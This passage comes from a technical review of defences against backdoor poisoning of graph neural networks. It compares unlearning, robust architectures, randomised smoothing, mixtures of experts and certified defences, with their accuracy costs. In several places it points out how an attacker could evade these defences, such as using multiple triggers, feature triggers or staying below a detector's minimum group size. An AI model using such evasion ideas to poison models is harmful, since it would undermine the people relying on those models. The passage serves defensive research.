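If unlearning works because missed triggers resemble detected ones, an attacker can counter it by using several different triggers. Suppose the two-feature example has a third feature, $x_3$, which is also zero on ordinary nodes. Half the victims have trigger nodes with $x_2=1$, the other half have trigger nodes with $x_3=1$, and all are labelled B. If the detector finds only victims of the first kind, unlearning lowers the weight on $x_2$ but not the weight on $x_3$, so the attacker can still use the second trigger.

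RIGBD has a similar problem with several target classes, because it unlearns only one. PRAETORIAN and DShield can handle more than one target class. Yu and colleagues tested DShield against pairs of attacks, in which each attack had its own target class and half of the victims.

| Pair of attacks | Cora, no defence | Cora, DShield | PubMed, no defence | PubMed, DShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA and LGCB (both dirty-label) | 97.91% | 0.49% | 88.73% | 0.15% |
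| UGBA and GCBA (dirty-label and clean-label) | 88.07% | 3.94% | 91.89% | 2.92% |
| GCBA and PerCBA (both clean-label) | 74.78% | 8.49% | 89.01% | 13.39% |

On PubMed, these rates are far below the 38% to 40% measured on models trained without any poison. DShield therefore undid the effect of the poisoned training data and also reduced the effect that the triggers would have had on a clean model, which deletion cannot do.

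PRAETORIAN also did well when attacks used several target classes, with an ASR of zero for DPGBA and 2.2% for UGBA. However, it found over 92% of the victims and trigger nodes in those tests, so the results don't show much about how it handles triggers the detector misses. An attacker could exploit missed triggers by combining GTA with SPEAR and giving both the same target class. RIGBD might find GTA's victims and unlearn their triggers, but its edge dropping would not reveal SPEAR's victims. Detection would appear to have worked because of the long run of matching labels at the top of the ranking, while the feature trigger could remain effective.

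## Robust models and guarantees that need no detection

Unlearning depends on a detector finding the right nodes, and a defender usually can't check whether it has. Other defences need no detector. Some change the model so that one malicious neighbour has less influence, and others come with a proof that an attack below a certain size cannot change a prediction.

### Architectures built for other attacks

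GNNGuard and RobustGCN are designed to resist attackers who add or delete edges to make a model less accurate. Both give some of a node's neighbours less weight when averaging their features. GNNGuard compares the two nodes joined by each edge, filters out edges between dissimilar nodes and adjusts the weights of the remaining edges during training. RobustGCN represents each node by a Gaussian distribution instead of a single vector, and gives less weight to neighbours with a high variance, which indicates uncertainty.

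Zhang and colleagues tested both against backdoors. The table gives the ASR.

| Attack | Defence | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | None | 98.98% | 93.09% | 88.45% | 75.34% |
| GTA | GNNGuard | 40.22% | 26.93% | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| GTA | RobustGCN | 90.46% | 93.12% | 85.42% | 70.95% |
| UGBA | None | 98.76% | 96.42% | 93.14% | 98.82% |
| UGBA | GNNGuard | 43.17% | 98.97% | 96.93% | 95.21% |
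| UGBA | RobustGCN | 98.67% | 99.90% | 32.17% | 90.35% |
| DPGBA | None | 97.72% | 98.63% | 90.79% | 95.63% |
| DPGBA | GNNGuard | 85.61% | 44.12% | 95.85% | 94.66% |
| DPGBA | RobustGCN | 96.68% | 94.88% | 24.60% | 90.09% |

GNNGuard has much the same strengths as Prune, which also relies on similarity. GNNGuard works best against GTA and usually fails against UGBA, though other studies report quite different figures. RobustGCN has little effect except on Flickr. GNNGuard lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points on Cora and by 10 to 13 on Citeseer, and RobustGCN lowered it by 5 to 10 on OGB-arxiv.

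One reason for these failures is that the model learns its weights on the poisoned graph with the defence already in place. In the two-feature example from the first section, a trigger node with the values (−1, 1) moves its victim's score to +0.2, which puts the victim in class B. The trigger node's cosine similarity to a victim at (−1, 0) is 0.71, while that of the ordinary neighbours is 1. If the model weights neighbours by similarity and the weight $w$ on the second feature stays at 6, the victim's score drops to about −0.1 and the victim returns to class A. But training can raise $w$ to 7, which restores the backdoor without affecting ordinary nodes, because their second feature is zero. Reducing a trigger node's weight therefore does little unless that weight falls almost to zero. RobustGCN probably has a similar problem, because it learns the variances too and nothing in training favours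 a high variance for a trigger node that helps predict the victims' labels.

### Voting over thinned graphs

Randomised smoothing drops edges at random, as RIGBD does, but uses the resulting copies of the graph to classify nodes rather than to find poisoned ones. The trained model runs on every copy, and each node's final prediction is the class the model predicts most often for it.

At a drop rate of 0.5, an edge between a trigger and its victim survives in half of the copies on average. The copies with the trigger mostly vote for the target class and the rest vote for other classes, so the target class should have about an even chance of winning the vote for each test node.

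Zhang and colleagues' main results are consistent with this. They say only that the drop rate was above 0.5. The ASR was between 40% and 58% in 16 of 18 combinations of attack and graph, and lower for UGBA (20.69%) and DPGBA (27.94%) on Flickr. They also tested drop rates of 0.7 and 0.8 on three graphs. The table gives ASR and clean accuracy for DPGBA.

| Drop rate | Copies that keep a given edge | Cora | PubMed | OGB-arxiv |
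|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 100% | 97.72% / 83.34% | 98.63% / 85.22% | 95.63% / 65.72% |
| Main test (above 0.5) | up to 50% | 51.29% / 69.63% | 48.83% / 85.44% | 41.18% / 58.44% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 40.96% / 68.52% | 36.31% / 84.98% | 32.81% / 56.66% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 35.79% / 66.30% | 27.13% / 85.74% | 23.41% / 54.45% |

The results at the higher drop rates are worse than a vote should produce. With 21 copies, a trigger attached by one edge would survive in a majority of copies for only 2.6% of nodes at a drop rate of 0.7, and for 0.1% at 0.8. But on OGB-arxiv, the measured ASR is close to the share of copies that keep the edge, as one would expect from a single thinned graph. The test may therefore have used very few copies, in which case more copies could lower the ASR considerably.

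More copies would not restore the lost accuracy, because at a drop rate of 0.8, a Cora node with four neighbours loses all of them in 41% of copies. Extra trigger edges also help the attacker. If three edges connect the trigger to the victim, at least one survives in 66% of copies at a drop rate of 0.7. Triggers in node features remain in every copy.

### A mixture of experts

A mixture of experts combines several networks, called experts, with a router that selects which of them to use for each input. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (Feng, Ma and Dai, 2025) introduces RGMoE, a mixture of experts built from GNNs. The router, also a GNN, scores every expert for each node, and the model adds up the outputs of the highest-scoring experts, weighted by their scores.

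The idea for RGMoE came from an experiment with an ordinary mixture of 48 experts. When Feng and colleagues poisoned OGB-arxiv with the UGBA attack, about a fifth of the experts had an attack success rate (ASR) below 20%, so they had hardly learned the backdoor. But the router sent fewer than 20% of the attacked nodes to these experts. RGMoE therefore needs more experts that resist the backdoor and a router that selects them.

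To keep the experts different, RGMoE estimates how much each neighbour contributes to an expert's output. The estimate uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For expert $k$ and node $v$, the contributions of all the neighbours form a vector $I_v^k$. The training loss includes a penalty for every pair of experts $i$ and $j$ whose vectors are too similar:

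$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(I_v^i,I_v^j)-m\big),$$

where $m$ is the similarity that the loss tolerates.

Suppose a node has three ordinary neighbours and one trigger node, listed last. Two experts with the vectors (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both rely on the trigger. Their cosine similarity is almost 1, so with $m=0.5$ the penalty is about 0.5. A third expert with the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) has a similarity of only 0.3 to the first, so that pair incurs no penalty. Training therefore favours a mixture in which some experts rely on the ordinary neighbours. The penalty can't have this effect for a node whose only neighbour is the trigger, because vectors with a single positive entry always have a cosine similarity of 1.

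Feng and colleagues then fine-tune the router, which involves a form of detection. They measure how much the experts disagree about each node and flag nodes whose disagreement is more than one standard deviation above the mean. For flagged nodes, the router trains on the average of all the experts' predictions instead of the recorded label. The defender can also multiply the probability of the originally predicted class by a factor below 1 and rescale the result.

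If 36 of 48 experts are certain of the target class and 12 are certain of class A, the average is 75% for the target and 25% for A. Training on this average would still teach the router to prefer experts that have learned the backdoor. With a factor of 0.2, the target's share falls to 37.5% and A's rises to 62.5%. The flagging rule is loose and would select about 16% of the nodes if disagreement followed a bell curve. But wrongly flagging a clean node does less harm here than in unlearning, because the node gets a softer label, whereas unlearning trains the model against the correct one.

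In Feng and colleagues' tests of RGMoE against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on the four standard graphs, the highest ASR was 3.24%, for GTA on OGB-arxiv. Under DPGBA, ASR was at most 0.62%. Clean accuracy was never more than 0.15 percentage points below that of the undefended GCN, and on Flickr it was 4 to 7 points higher. RGMoE also helped against an attack that changes edges to lower overall accuracy. When that attack altered 10% of the edges on OGB-arxiv, RGMoE's accuracy was 39.94%, compared with 34.52% for a GCN.

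These results needed a large mixture. With 12 experts, DPGBA's ASR was above 25% on Cora, PubMed and OGB-arxiv, and it fell to nearly zero only with 48. The model uses a sixth of the experts for each node, so the larger mixture runs eight GNNs and the router. The attacker could poison 5% of the nodes, or 3% on OGB-arxiv, where that is about 5,000 nodes, many more than in most other studies. Feng and colleagues did not test feature triggers, and making experts rely on different neighbours offers no obvious protection when the trigger is in the node's own features.

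### What a certificate proves

Low attack success rates in experiments don't rule out a better attack. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that a particular prediction stays the same under every attack of a given kind and size. Certified accuracy, the usual measure, is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof holds, and it falls as the permitted attack size grows.

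A proof that covers only the training data gives no guarantee when a trigger appears at test time. A proof can cover this case by allowing limited changes to both the training data and the test node, or by assuming the model is already poisoned and showing that attaching a trigger will not change its prediction. The second kind of proof doesn't guarantee that the prediction was correct before the attacker attached the trigger.

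### One vote for each part of the graph

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents PGNNCert, which limits how many classifiers' votes an attacker can influence. The defender divides the graph's edges into $S$ parts, trains a separate classifier on each part and takes a majority vote. A hash function, which turns the identity of an edge or node into a seemingly random but repeatable number, determines the division, so adding an edge doesn't move any of the others.

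Suppose the defender uses 100 parts, and a node gets 60 votes for class A, 30 for class B and 10 for other classes. The attacker does most damage by turning votes for A into votes for B, and each such change reduces the lead of 30 by two. After 14 changes the result is 46 to 44, and A still wins. After 15 it is 45 to 45, and the class with the lower index wins. In general, if $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the votes for the top two classes, the prediction is safe as long as the number of changed classifiers is at most

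$$P=\left\lfloor\frac{n_A-n_B-t}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if B would win a tie and 0 otherwise. So $P$ is 14 or 15 here.

The amount of poisoning this tolerates depends on how the graph is divided. In the edge-based version, each edge belongs to one part, so adding or deleting an edge affects at most one classifier. A trigger made of three fully linked nodes, with one edge to its victim, has four edges. A guarantee that tolerates fourteen changed votes therefore covers three such triggers.

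In the node-based version, the defender splits every edge into two directed ones and puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same part. A new node can then influence its neighbours in only one part, however many edges it has. Each three-node trigger can therefore change at most three votes, so a guarantee that tolerates 14 changed votes covers four triggers. Changing an edge between existing nodes can affect two parts, and therefore two votes.

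Li and colleagues use 50 parts for node classification by default, so even a unanimous vote tolerates only 25 changed classifiers. The usual attack on Cora exceeds this limit by adding 30 trigger nodes. Using more parts raises the limit but leaves each classifier with fewer edges. With a GCN, accuracy fell from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML, a different version of the Cora graph, and from 86% to 83% or 85% on PubMed, depending on how the graph was divided. Training and prediction also take up to 50 times as much computation, although the classifiers can run in parallel.

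A more basic limitation for backdoors is that the proof covers added and deleted nodes and edges in the training data but not changed labels. Every classifier trains on the same labels, so a single wrong label could affect all 50. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to dirty-label attacks, however few victims they have. It also doesn't cover triggers at test time, though the counting argument could probably be extended to them, since a three-node trigger on the test node would affect at most three more votes in the node-based version.

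### When the parts become too sparse

A simple alternative to PGNNCert is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that here classifies each node from its own features and ignores the edges, so no change to the edges can affect it. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, ran the node-based version of PGNNCert with 60 parts and found that its certified accuracy was below an MLP's on every graph they tested. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, so each part contains only about 130 edges. Most nodes have no neighbours, and the GNNs have to work much like MLPs. The researchers also note that PGNNCert's guarantee for changed features fails in node classification, because every node's features appear in every part.

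An MLP is also immune to subgraph triggers, because it ignores edges and a trigger node therefore cannot influence its victim. The victims' wrong labels can still do some damage. In Gosch and colleagues' tests, an MLP was 8.4 percentage points less accurate than a GCN on Cora and 10.6 points less accurate on PubMed, but 2.9 points more accurate on CiteSeer. These differences provide a rough benchmark for any defence against subgraph triggers. Randomised smoothing lowered accuracy on Cora by 9 to 14 points and still left an ASR above 50%, so a defender there would do better to use an MLP.

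Gosch and colleagues' own method, ST-GPA, fills in the sparse parts. It can divide the labels as well as the edges, which lets it cover wrong labels. With 80 parts on Cora-ML, each classifier has about ten labels for seven classes, and the accuracy of the vote falls to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single GCN. ST-GPA creates additional labels by passing the known ones along the edges:

$$S^{(i+1)}=\alpha\tilde A S^{(i)}+(1-\alpha)Y.$$

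Here $Y$ contains the known labels in that part, $S^{(i)}$ holds each node's score for every class after $i$ rounds, and $\tilde A$ is the adjacency matrix scaled by node degree. With $\alpha=0.9$, most of a node's new score comes from its neighbours. ST-GPA keeps the 50 highest-scoring nodes in each class as extra labelled examples, trains a GNN on the enlarged set, and then adds the GNN's most confident predictions to it. When the defender divides the edges, ST-GPA instead adds edges between nodes that a first classifier confidently places in the same class.

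These additions don't weaken the proof, because each part creates its own labels or edges without using the other parts' shares of the data, so a changed label or edge still affects only one vote. With 80 parts, the method can tolerate at most 40 changed labels, and with 800 parts at most 400 changed edges. Certified accuracy falls well before those limits. On a small two-class version of Cora-ML, it was 66.5% with 5% of the labels changed and 36.2% with 10%. In the main comparison, clean accuracy was about 80% when the certificate covered labels, 76% when it covered edges and 67% when it covered both.

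A dirty-label attack with a subgraph trigger requires the certificate for both labels and edges, the weakest of the three. On the smaller graphs, labels and edges are so sparse that ST-GPA can use only about ten parts, so it tolerates at most five changes. Giving one victim a wrong label and a four-edge trigger already requires five changes. In practice, Gosch and colleagues found hardly any usable certified accuracy on these graphs against even one changed label or edge.

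The proof also assumes that the nodes and their features stay the same, so it covers triggers made by rewiring existing nodes but not triggers made of new nodes. It applies to the graph used for training, which already contains the test nodes. Changed edges around test nodes therefore count towards the limit, but a trigger that the attacker attaches after training doesn't. The method of filling in labels and edges relies on homophily. It began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class and worked well when more than 70% did.

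### A certificate for features in training and test data

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) presents QPCert, a certificate for backdoor attacks that change the features of both some training nodes and the test node. It assumes that each node's features change by at most a distance $\delta$ and that labels and edges stay the same. Of the 15 earlier certificates the paper reviews, three cover backdoors and one works for node classification, but none does both.

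The proof has to account for how training responds to every permitted change, which is normally intractable for a neural network. QPCert relies on a known result about very wide networks. As the layers become infinitely wide, a GNN trained with a suitable loss gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that compares each new example with the labelled ones. For two classes, written as $y_i=+1$ and $y_i=-1$, its score for test node $t$ is

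$$f(t)=\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}.$$

The kernel $Q_{ti}$ measures how similar node $t$ is to labelled node $i$ under that GNN, and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$. The sign of the score gives the predicted class.

Suppose each class has one labelled node with a weight of 1, and the two nodes' similarities to the test node are 0.8 and 0.3. The score is $0.8-0.3=+0.5$. If the attacker can shift each similarity by at most 0.2, the worst score is $0.6-0.5=+0.1$, and the prediction is safe. With shifts of 0.3, the worst score is −0.1 and the proof fails. Poisoning also changes the weights, so QPCert bounds every similarity and uses an optimisation program to search for the lowest score that any permitted combination of similarities and weights could produce. The certificate holds if that score has the original sign.

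Certifying a prediction this way doesn't reduce accuracy, because the model doesn't change. But the optimisation problem has $(m+1)^2+5m$ variables for $m$ labelled nodes, and $2m$ of them can only be 0 or 1, which makes it especially hard to solve. The two-class experiments had 20 labelled nodes, which means 541 variables. The roughly 13,500 labelled nodes of OGB-arxiv would require more than 180 million. For networks of ordinary width, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if the layers are wide enough.

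In these tests, GNNs mostly had a higher certified accuracy than an MLP, which doesn't use the edges. This is probably because averaging over neighbours dilutes a change to any one node's features. With certificates against changed edges, the MLP has the advantage. When the attacker could change only unlabelled training nodes, nearly all the GNNs were ahead of the MLP on a two-class version of Cora-ML for $\delta$ up to 0.1. Those experiments used continuous text embeddings as features, but 0.1 is small compared with the change on the standard Cora graph, where adding one word to a paper changes a feature from 0 to 1. SPEAR and the clean-label attacks GCBA and PerCBA change many such features, and SPEAR changes labels too.

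### Voting over pieces of a whole graph

*GraphProt* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the model is already backdoored. The method classifies whole graphs, such as molecules, and needs only the test graph and the ability to query the model. It first removes nodes that look unusual in both their features and their connections. It then samples five small subgraphs, each with about 20% of the remaining nodes, and takes a majority vote. A small sample rarely includes enough of the trigger to activate the backdoor.

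The three versions differ in how they sample. On six datasets, the version that spreads its samples across different regions of the graph cut GTA's ASR on GCNs from 74–100% to 11–18%. GTA's triggers had a similar ASR, 9–21%, on models without a backdoor. Accuracy on clean graphs fell by 2 to 5 percentage points.

The certificate covers only the version that samples nodes at random. It limits how often a sample can include part of the trigger. If a graph has $n$ ordinary nodes and $r$ trigger nodes, and the defender draws $s$ nodes with replacement, the chance of drawing no trigger node is

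$$\left(\frac{n}{n+r}\right)^s.$$

Graphs in the AIDS dataset of molecules have about 16 nodes on average, so a 20% sample contains three nodes. With four trigger nodes, 51% of samples contain none of them. If the model always predicts the correct class on samples without trigger nodes, that class keeps its majority whatever the backdoor does to the other samples. With five trigger nodes, the size used in the experiments, the share falls to 44% and the guarantee no longer holds.

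The proof applies to any model, however the attacker poisoned its training, but the method greatly reduces accuracy. With 1,000 samples per graph, certified accuracy was 36.0% on AIDS and 24.1% on another set of molecules, NCI1. The theorem covers only the sampling and the vote. The initial filtering uses the whole graph, so a trigger could influence which nodes it removes.

The same calculation applies to a node classifier that takes a majority vote over thinned copies of the graph. At a drop rate of 0.7, a one-edge trigger is absent from 70% of the copies on average. With enough copies, the trigger can't change the result if more than five-sevenths of the trigger-free copies agree on a class, because that class then has a majority overall. With two trigger edges, only 49% of the copies lose both, so no guarantee is possible. A drop rate of 0.8 extends the guarantee to three edges, but only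 for nodes on which nearly 98% of the trigger-free copies agree.

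## Balancing clean accuracy against backdoor resistance

Voting over thinned or divided graphs can lower clean accuracy by ten points or more. Detection followed by unlearning usually reduces it by only a point or two, and the defended model sometimes scores higher than the undefended one. But an average over all nodes can hide a large loss in one class, and using the undefended model as the baseline makes the defense look better than it is.

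### Where the accuracy goes

A detector does some damage to the classifier every time it flags a clean node by mistake. If the defender deletes the node, the classifier has one fewer correct label to learn from. If the defender unlearns it, the classifier trains against a correct label.

Removing edges also takes useful neighbours away from clean nodes. Yang and colleagues tested OD and Prune against GTA on OGB-arxiv. Both cut the ASR to zero, but clean accuracy fell from 62.66% without a defence to 38.90% with OD and 38.47% with Prune. Zhang and colleagues measured much smaller drops for the same combinations, from 65.76% to 65.23% with OD and 63.97% with Prune. Yang and colleagues ran the filters only during training, but this can't fully explain their larger drops, because the filters lowered clean accuracy by at most four points against the other attacks on that graph.

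Unlearning can also make the model misclassify real members of the target class. In the two-feature example, a node's score is the average of $x_1+6x_2$, and a positive score means class B. Suppose the model also adds a constant $b$, which starts at zero. Training can lower the suspects' scores by reducing the weight on $x_2$ or by reducing $b$. If $b$ falls to −0.3, the trigger still works on most victims, but every genuine class-B node whose score was between 0 and 0.3 moves to class A. Training on correctly labeled class-B nodes counteracts this change, so the damage depends on how many there are and how strongly the defender applies unlearning.

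### What flagging 3% of the nodes implies

CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest reconstruction errors, however many the attacker has poisoned. If $\pi$ is the poisoned share of the training graph, $\rho$ the flagged share and $r$ the recall, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,\pi}{\rho},\qquad r\le\frac{\rho}{\pi}.$$

The table applies this to the victim counts in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, with three trigger nodes per victim. The training graph consists of 80% of the original graph plus the trigger nodes.

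| Graph | Training nodes | Flagged at 3% | Poisoned | Highest possible precision | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,286 | 69 | 160 | 100% | 43% |
| PubMed | 16,254 | 488 | 640 | 100% | 76% |
| Flickr | 71,880 | 2,156 | 640 | 30% | 100% |
| OGB-arxiv | 137,169 | 4,115 | 2,260 | 55% | 100% |

Feature triggers make precision worse because they add no trigger nodes. Under SPEAR, OGB-arxiv has only 565 poisoned nodes, so precision cannot exceed 14%, and on Flickr the limit is about 7%. On an unattacked graph, every flagged node is a false alarm.

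CoGBD's recall against DPGBA on OGB-arxiv implies that it catches about 1,660 poisoned nodes, so the other 2,460 or so nodes it flags are clean. If a tenth of these clean nodes have labels, CoGBD unlearns about 250 correct labels and cuts all the edges of the other 2,200 or so. That would remove roughly 3% of the graph's ordinary edges if those nodes have an average number of neighbours.

On Cora with 40 victims, flagging 3% of nodes would miss 91 poisoned nodes even if the ranking were perfect. With 10 victims, the same rule would flag 66 nodes when only 40 are poisoned. The right share to flag therefore depends on the size of the attack, which the defender doesn't know.

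*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* gives 3% as the default and lists no other value for individual graphs. However, its reported recall requires at least 5.1% of the nodes for UGBA on Cora and at least 3.7% for DPGBA on PubMed, so a defender who uses 3% shouldn't expect the same recall.

The paper varies the share of nodes flagged only on OGB-arxiv. Raising it from 3% to 10% flags over 9,000 more clean nodes, yet accuracy fell by only 1.3 to 1.8 points under the three subgraph attacks and by 0.04 points under SPEAR. Flagging more nodes didn't always improve resistance. GTA's ASR was zero at every share up to 8% but 24.37% at 10%, probably because so many wrongly flagged nodes disturbed the training.

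False alarms lowered clean accuracy more than they did with CoGBD when Yang and colleagues made PRAETORIAN flag a fixed share of PubMed nodes. When it flagged the top 1%, about 160 of the 200 suspected victims were clean, and clean accuracy was 80.93%, compared with 84.24% under the method's usual gap rule. Larger shares, up to 15%, gave between 79.01% and 80.83%, so most of the loss had already occurred at 1%. One likely reason for the difference between the methods is that PRAETORIAN unlearns every suspect at full strength.

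### How hard to push

CoGBD's constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of unlearning relative to ordinary training. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* varies it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on OGB-arxiv under all four attacks. Raising $\lambda$ lowers the ASR but also gradually lowers clean accuracy. The paper's preferred value in most cases is 0.1, which already gives a low ASR and keeps most of the clean accuracy.

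A small calculation shows why such a weak push may be best when many suspects are clean. Suppose the model cannot tell one correctly labelled node from $m$ false suspects of the same class, and gives them all the probability $p$ for that class. Ignoring CoGBD's node weights, their combined push towards the correct class is

$$(1-m\lambda)(1-p).$$

Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the number of false suspects needed to cancel the correct label from one to ten. It also weakens the push on each real victim, but hundreds of victims share the same trigger, so their effects add up.

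This argument supports 0.1 less strongly on Cora, where the flagged nodes may be mostly poisoned and each attack has far fewer victims. The paper doesn't repeat the sweep there.

CoGBD has another constant, the temperature, which controls how sharply a node's weight depends on its error. Tuning it did not require trading accuracy for resistance on OGB-arxiv, where both were best at temperatures between 0.4 and 0.6. UGBA's ASR rose to 5.81% at 0.1 and 6.07% at 1.0, and clean accuracy also fell towards both ends of the range.

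### What a defence costs when nobody has attacked

Most graphs a defender screens will probably be clean, so accuracy lost on clean graphs matters more often than accuracy lost under attack. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when each defence runs on a graph without triggers. Each figure comes from the paper that introduced the method and uses that paper's undefended model as the baseline.

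| Graph | CoGBD | RIGBD | PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | −0.37 | −0.37 | 0.00 |
| PubMed | −0.84 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Flickr | −0.44 | −0.39 | 0.00 |
| OGB-arxiv | +0.26 | −0.60 | −0.22 |

RIGBD also lost almost 0.4 points of clean accuracy on two other graphs, Citeseer and Physics. Accuracy fell in all six comparisons, so the loss is probably real, though small.

CoGBD cannot conclude that a graph is clean. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* attributes the small drop in accuracy on clean graphs to the weights, which are nearly equal when reconstruction errors don't separate the nodes. The drop may also be small because the code keeps suspects in the ordinary training sum, as the printed loss function implies, so the model still learns the correct labels of clean suspects. A version that removes suspects from that sum could lose more accuracy on a clean graph than the published figures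 suggest.

PRAETORIAN leaves training unchanged when it flags no nodes. Yang and colleagues ran it five times on each clean graph, and it flagged no nodes on Cora or Flickr. It flagged an average of 2.2 nodes on PubMed and 3.2 on OGB-arxiv, but the median was zero on both, so at most two of the five runs on each graph flagged anything. The average accuracy loss of 0.22 points on OGB-arxiv must therefore come from either one run that lost about 1.1 points or two runs that lost an average of about 0.55.

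That is a large effect for 16 flagged nodes in total. Unlearning is the likely cause, because deleting the flagged nodes without unlearning them changed accuracy on PubMed by 0.00 points. False alarms are rare with this method, but each one trains the model against a correct class, which can affect many other nodes.

The minimum group size, normally five, determines how often this happens. On PubMed, the 11 false positives over all runs were six nodes from one class and five from another, so no false group could have had more than six members. A minimum of seven would have prevented them all. On Cora, PRAETORIAN detected attacks equally well with a minimum of three, five, seven or nine. With a minimum of one, small groups of clean nodes passed the test, and average recall for trigger nodes fell from 92.43% to 80%.

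A higher minimum leaves small attacks undetected. A minimum of ten was too high for some of the ten-victim attacks on Cora, while on OGB-arxiv, with 565 victims, even a minimum of 100 left enough suspects. An attacker who knows the minimum can stay below it by using four victims, if four are enough to plant a backdoor. Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested no attacks with fewer than ten victims. With ten victims on Cora, DPGBA reached an ASR of about 90% without a defence.

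### Which nodes bear the cost

Yang and colleagues checked Cora and PubMed for false positives among hubs, small classes and unusual communities, the groups one would expect a detector to flag by mistake. None of the 100 best-connected nodes was a false positive in any run. Three of PubMed's 11 false positives were among the 5% of nodes with the most neighbours, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance, but one or two accidental groups are too little evidence for a pattern.

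The smallest of PubMed's three classes had no false positives, but it contains 20.8% of the nodes, so this is weak evidence about really small classes. Three of the 11 nodes were in the 10% of communities that differed most from the rest of the graph. The researchers also shifted the features of a natural community in Cora by up to eight standard deviations. This produced no false positives, so PRAETORIAN didn't flag a whole community as a backdoor for being unusual in the same way.

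The main worry with RIGBD is nodes with few neighbours. Zhang and colleagues compared the average detector scores of clean nodes that have one, two or three neighbours with those of UGBA's victim nodes.

| Graph | One neighbour | Two neighbours | Three neighbours | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 12.70 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 10.67 |
| Wisconsin | 0.64 | 1.94 | 1.48 | 6.08 |
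| Texas | 0.65 | 1.48 | 1.28 | 4.10 |

Nodes with one neighbour have low scores partly because RIGBD restores a node's edges after dropping all of them. On Cora, victims score about 19 times as high as clean nodes with two neighbours. On Wisconsin and Texas, where linked nodes often differ in class, the ratio is only about three. These are averages, so individual clean nodes may score higher than some victims.

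On Texas, with 20 victim nodes, RIGBD had a recall of 80% and a precision of 70%, which means it flagged about 16 real victims and seven clean nodes. Clean accuracy fell from 44.4% to 42.9% on Texas but rose from 50.0% to 53.5% on Cornell, a similar graph. Neither change means much, because each graph has only 183 nodes. The clean half of the test set has about 18, so a single node changes accuracy by more than five percentage points.

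CoGBD should do the most harm to nodes that differ from their neighbours, because its error score measures that difference directly. A node representing an interdisciplinary paper, for example, could lose all its edges. This would also harm its neighbours, especially those with few other links. A node with two neighbours loses half of them when CoGBD isolates one, while a node with fourteen loses 7%.

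The target class faces a separate risk because PRAETORIAN and RIGBD look for a run of suspects with the same label. Their false alarms are therefore nearly all genuine members of the supposed target class. CoGBD flags nodes without using their labels, so its false alarms are spread over all classes. On Cora, PRAETORIAN had a victim precision of 91.21% against DPGBA, which means it flagged about one clean node for every ten victims. If the target class has around 30 correctly labelled nodes, one clean node is about 3% of them.

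When a dataset has many classes, overall accuracy can hide a defence's failure on the target class. If OGB-arxiv's 40 classes were equally large, each would contribute about 1.6 points to an overall accuracy of 65%, so a defence that misclassified every node in the target class would lose only those 1.6 points. On Cora, which has seven classes, the same failure would lower accuracy by 12 points.

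*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, Yang et al. and Zhang et al. report clean accuracy only as an average over the test nodes, not separately for the target class, for nodes with few neighbours or for nodes unlike their neighbours. The audits of flagged nodes and detector scores show where mistakes are likely to begin, but unlearning can change predictions for nodes that no detector flagged.

### Why defended models can look better than undefended ones

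An undefended model learns from wrong labels and from fake neighbours the attacker added. Removing some of this poisoned data can raise accuracy even if the defence also does some harm, so the relevant comparison is with a model trained on the same graph before the attack. The table shows how much the choice of baseline matters for PRAETORIAN in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

| Test | Trained on clean graph | Poisoned, no defence | Poisoned, PRAETORIAN |
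|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, Cora | 83.56% | 75.85% | 76.89% |
| UGBA, Cora | 83.63% | 79.19% | 81.93% |
| GTA, PubMed | 85.23% | 82.09% | 83.18% |
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 65.07% | 62.66% | 65.68% |
| Average of all 16 tests | 69.45% | 67.89% | 68.83% |

On average, PRAETORIAN's clean accuracy is 0.94 points higher than the undefended model's but 0.62 points lower than that of a model trained on clean data. Against the GTA attack on Cora, it is one point higher than the undefended model's but almost seven points lower than the cleanly trained model's.

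Comparing a defence only with the undefended model also makes it look better when the attack is stronger. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of DPGBA victims on Cora from 10 to 160, undefended accuracy fell from 84.81% to 80.00%. RIGBD's accuracy also fell, from 85.56% to 84.07%, but its lead over the undefended model grew from 0.75 to 4.07 points. A GCN trained on the clean graph reached 84.44%, and RIGBD ranged from 1.5 points above that to 0.4 points below it.

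Differences that small on Cora may be due to chance. With 270 clean test nodes, a single run has a sampling error of about 2.2 points. All ten accuracies in that experiment match a whole number of correctly classified nodes out of 270. Averages over five runs would rarely do that, so these figures may come from single runs.

The clean baseline also has to use the same data split and training settings as the defended model. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* reports that the undefended model on OGB-arxiv scored 66.90% under SPEAR and 65.17% on the clean graph. Poisoning is unlikely to improve accuracy on clean papers, so the two models probably differed in their data split or training settings. CoGBD's 67.23% under SPEAR therefore doesn't show that it improves on clean training by two points.

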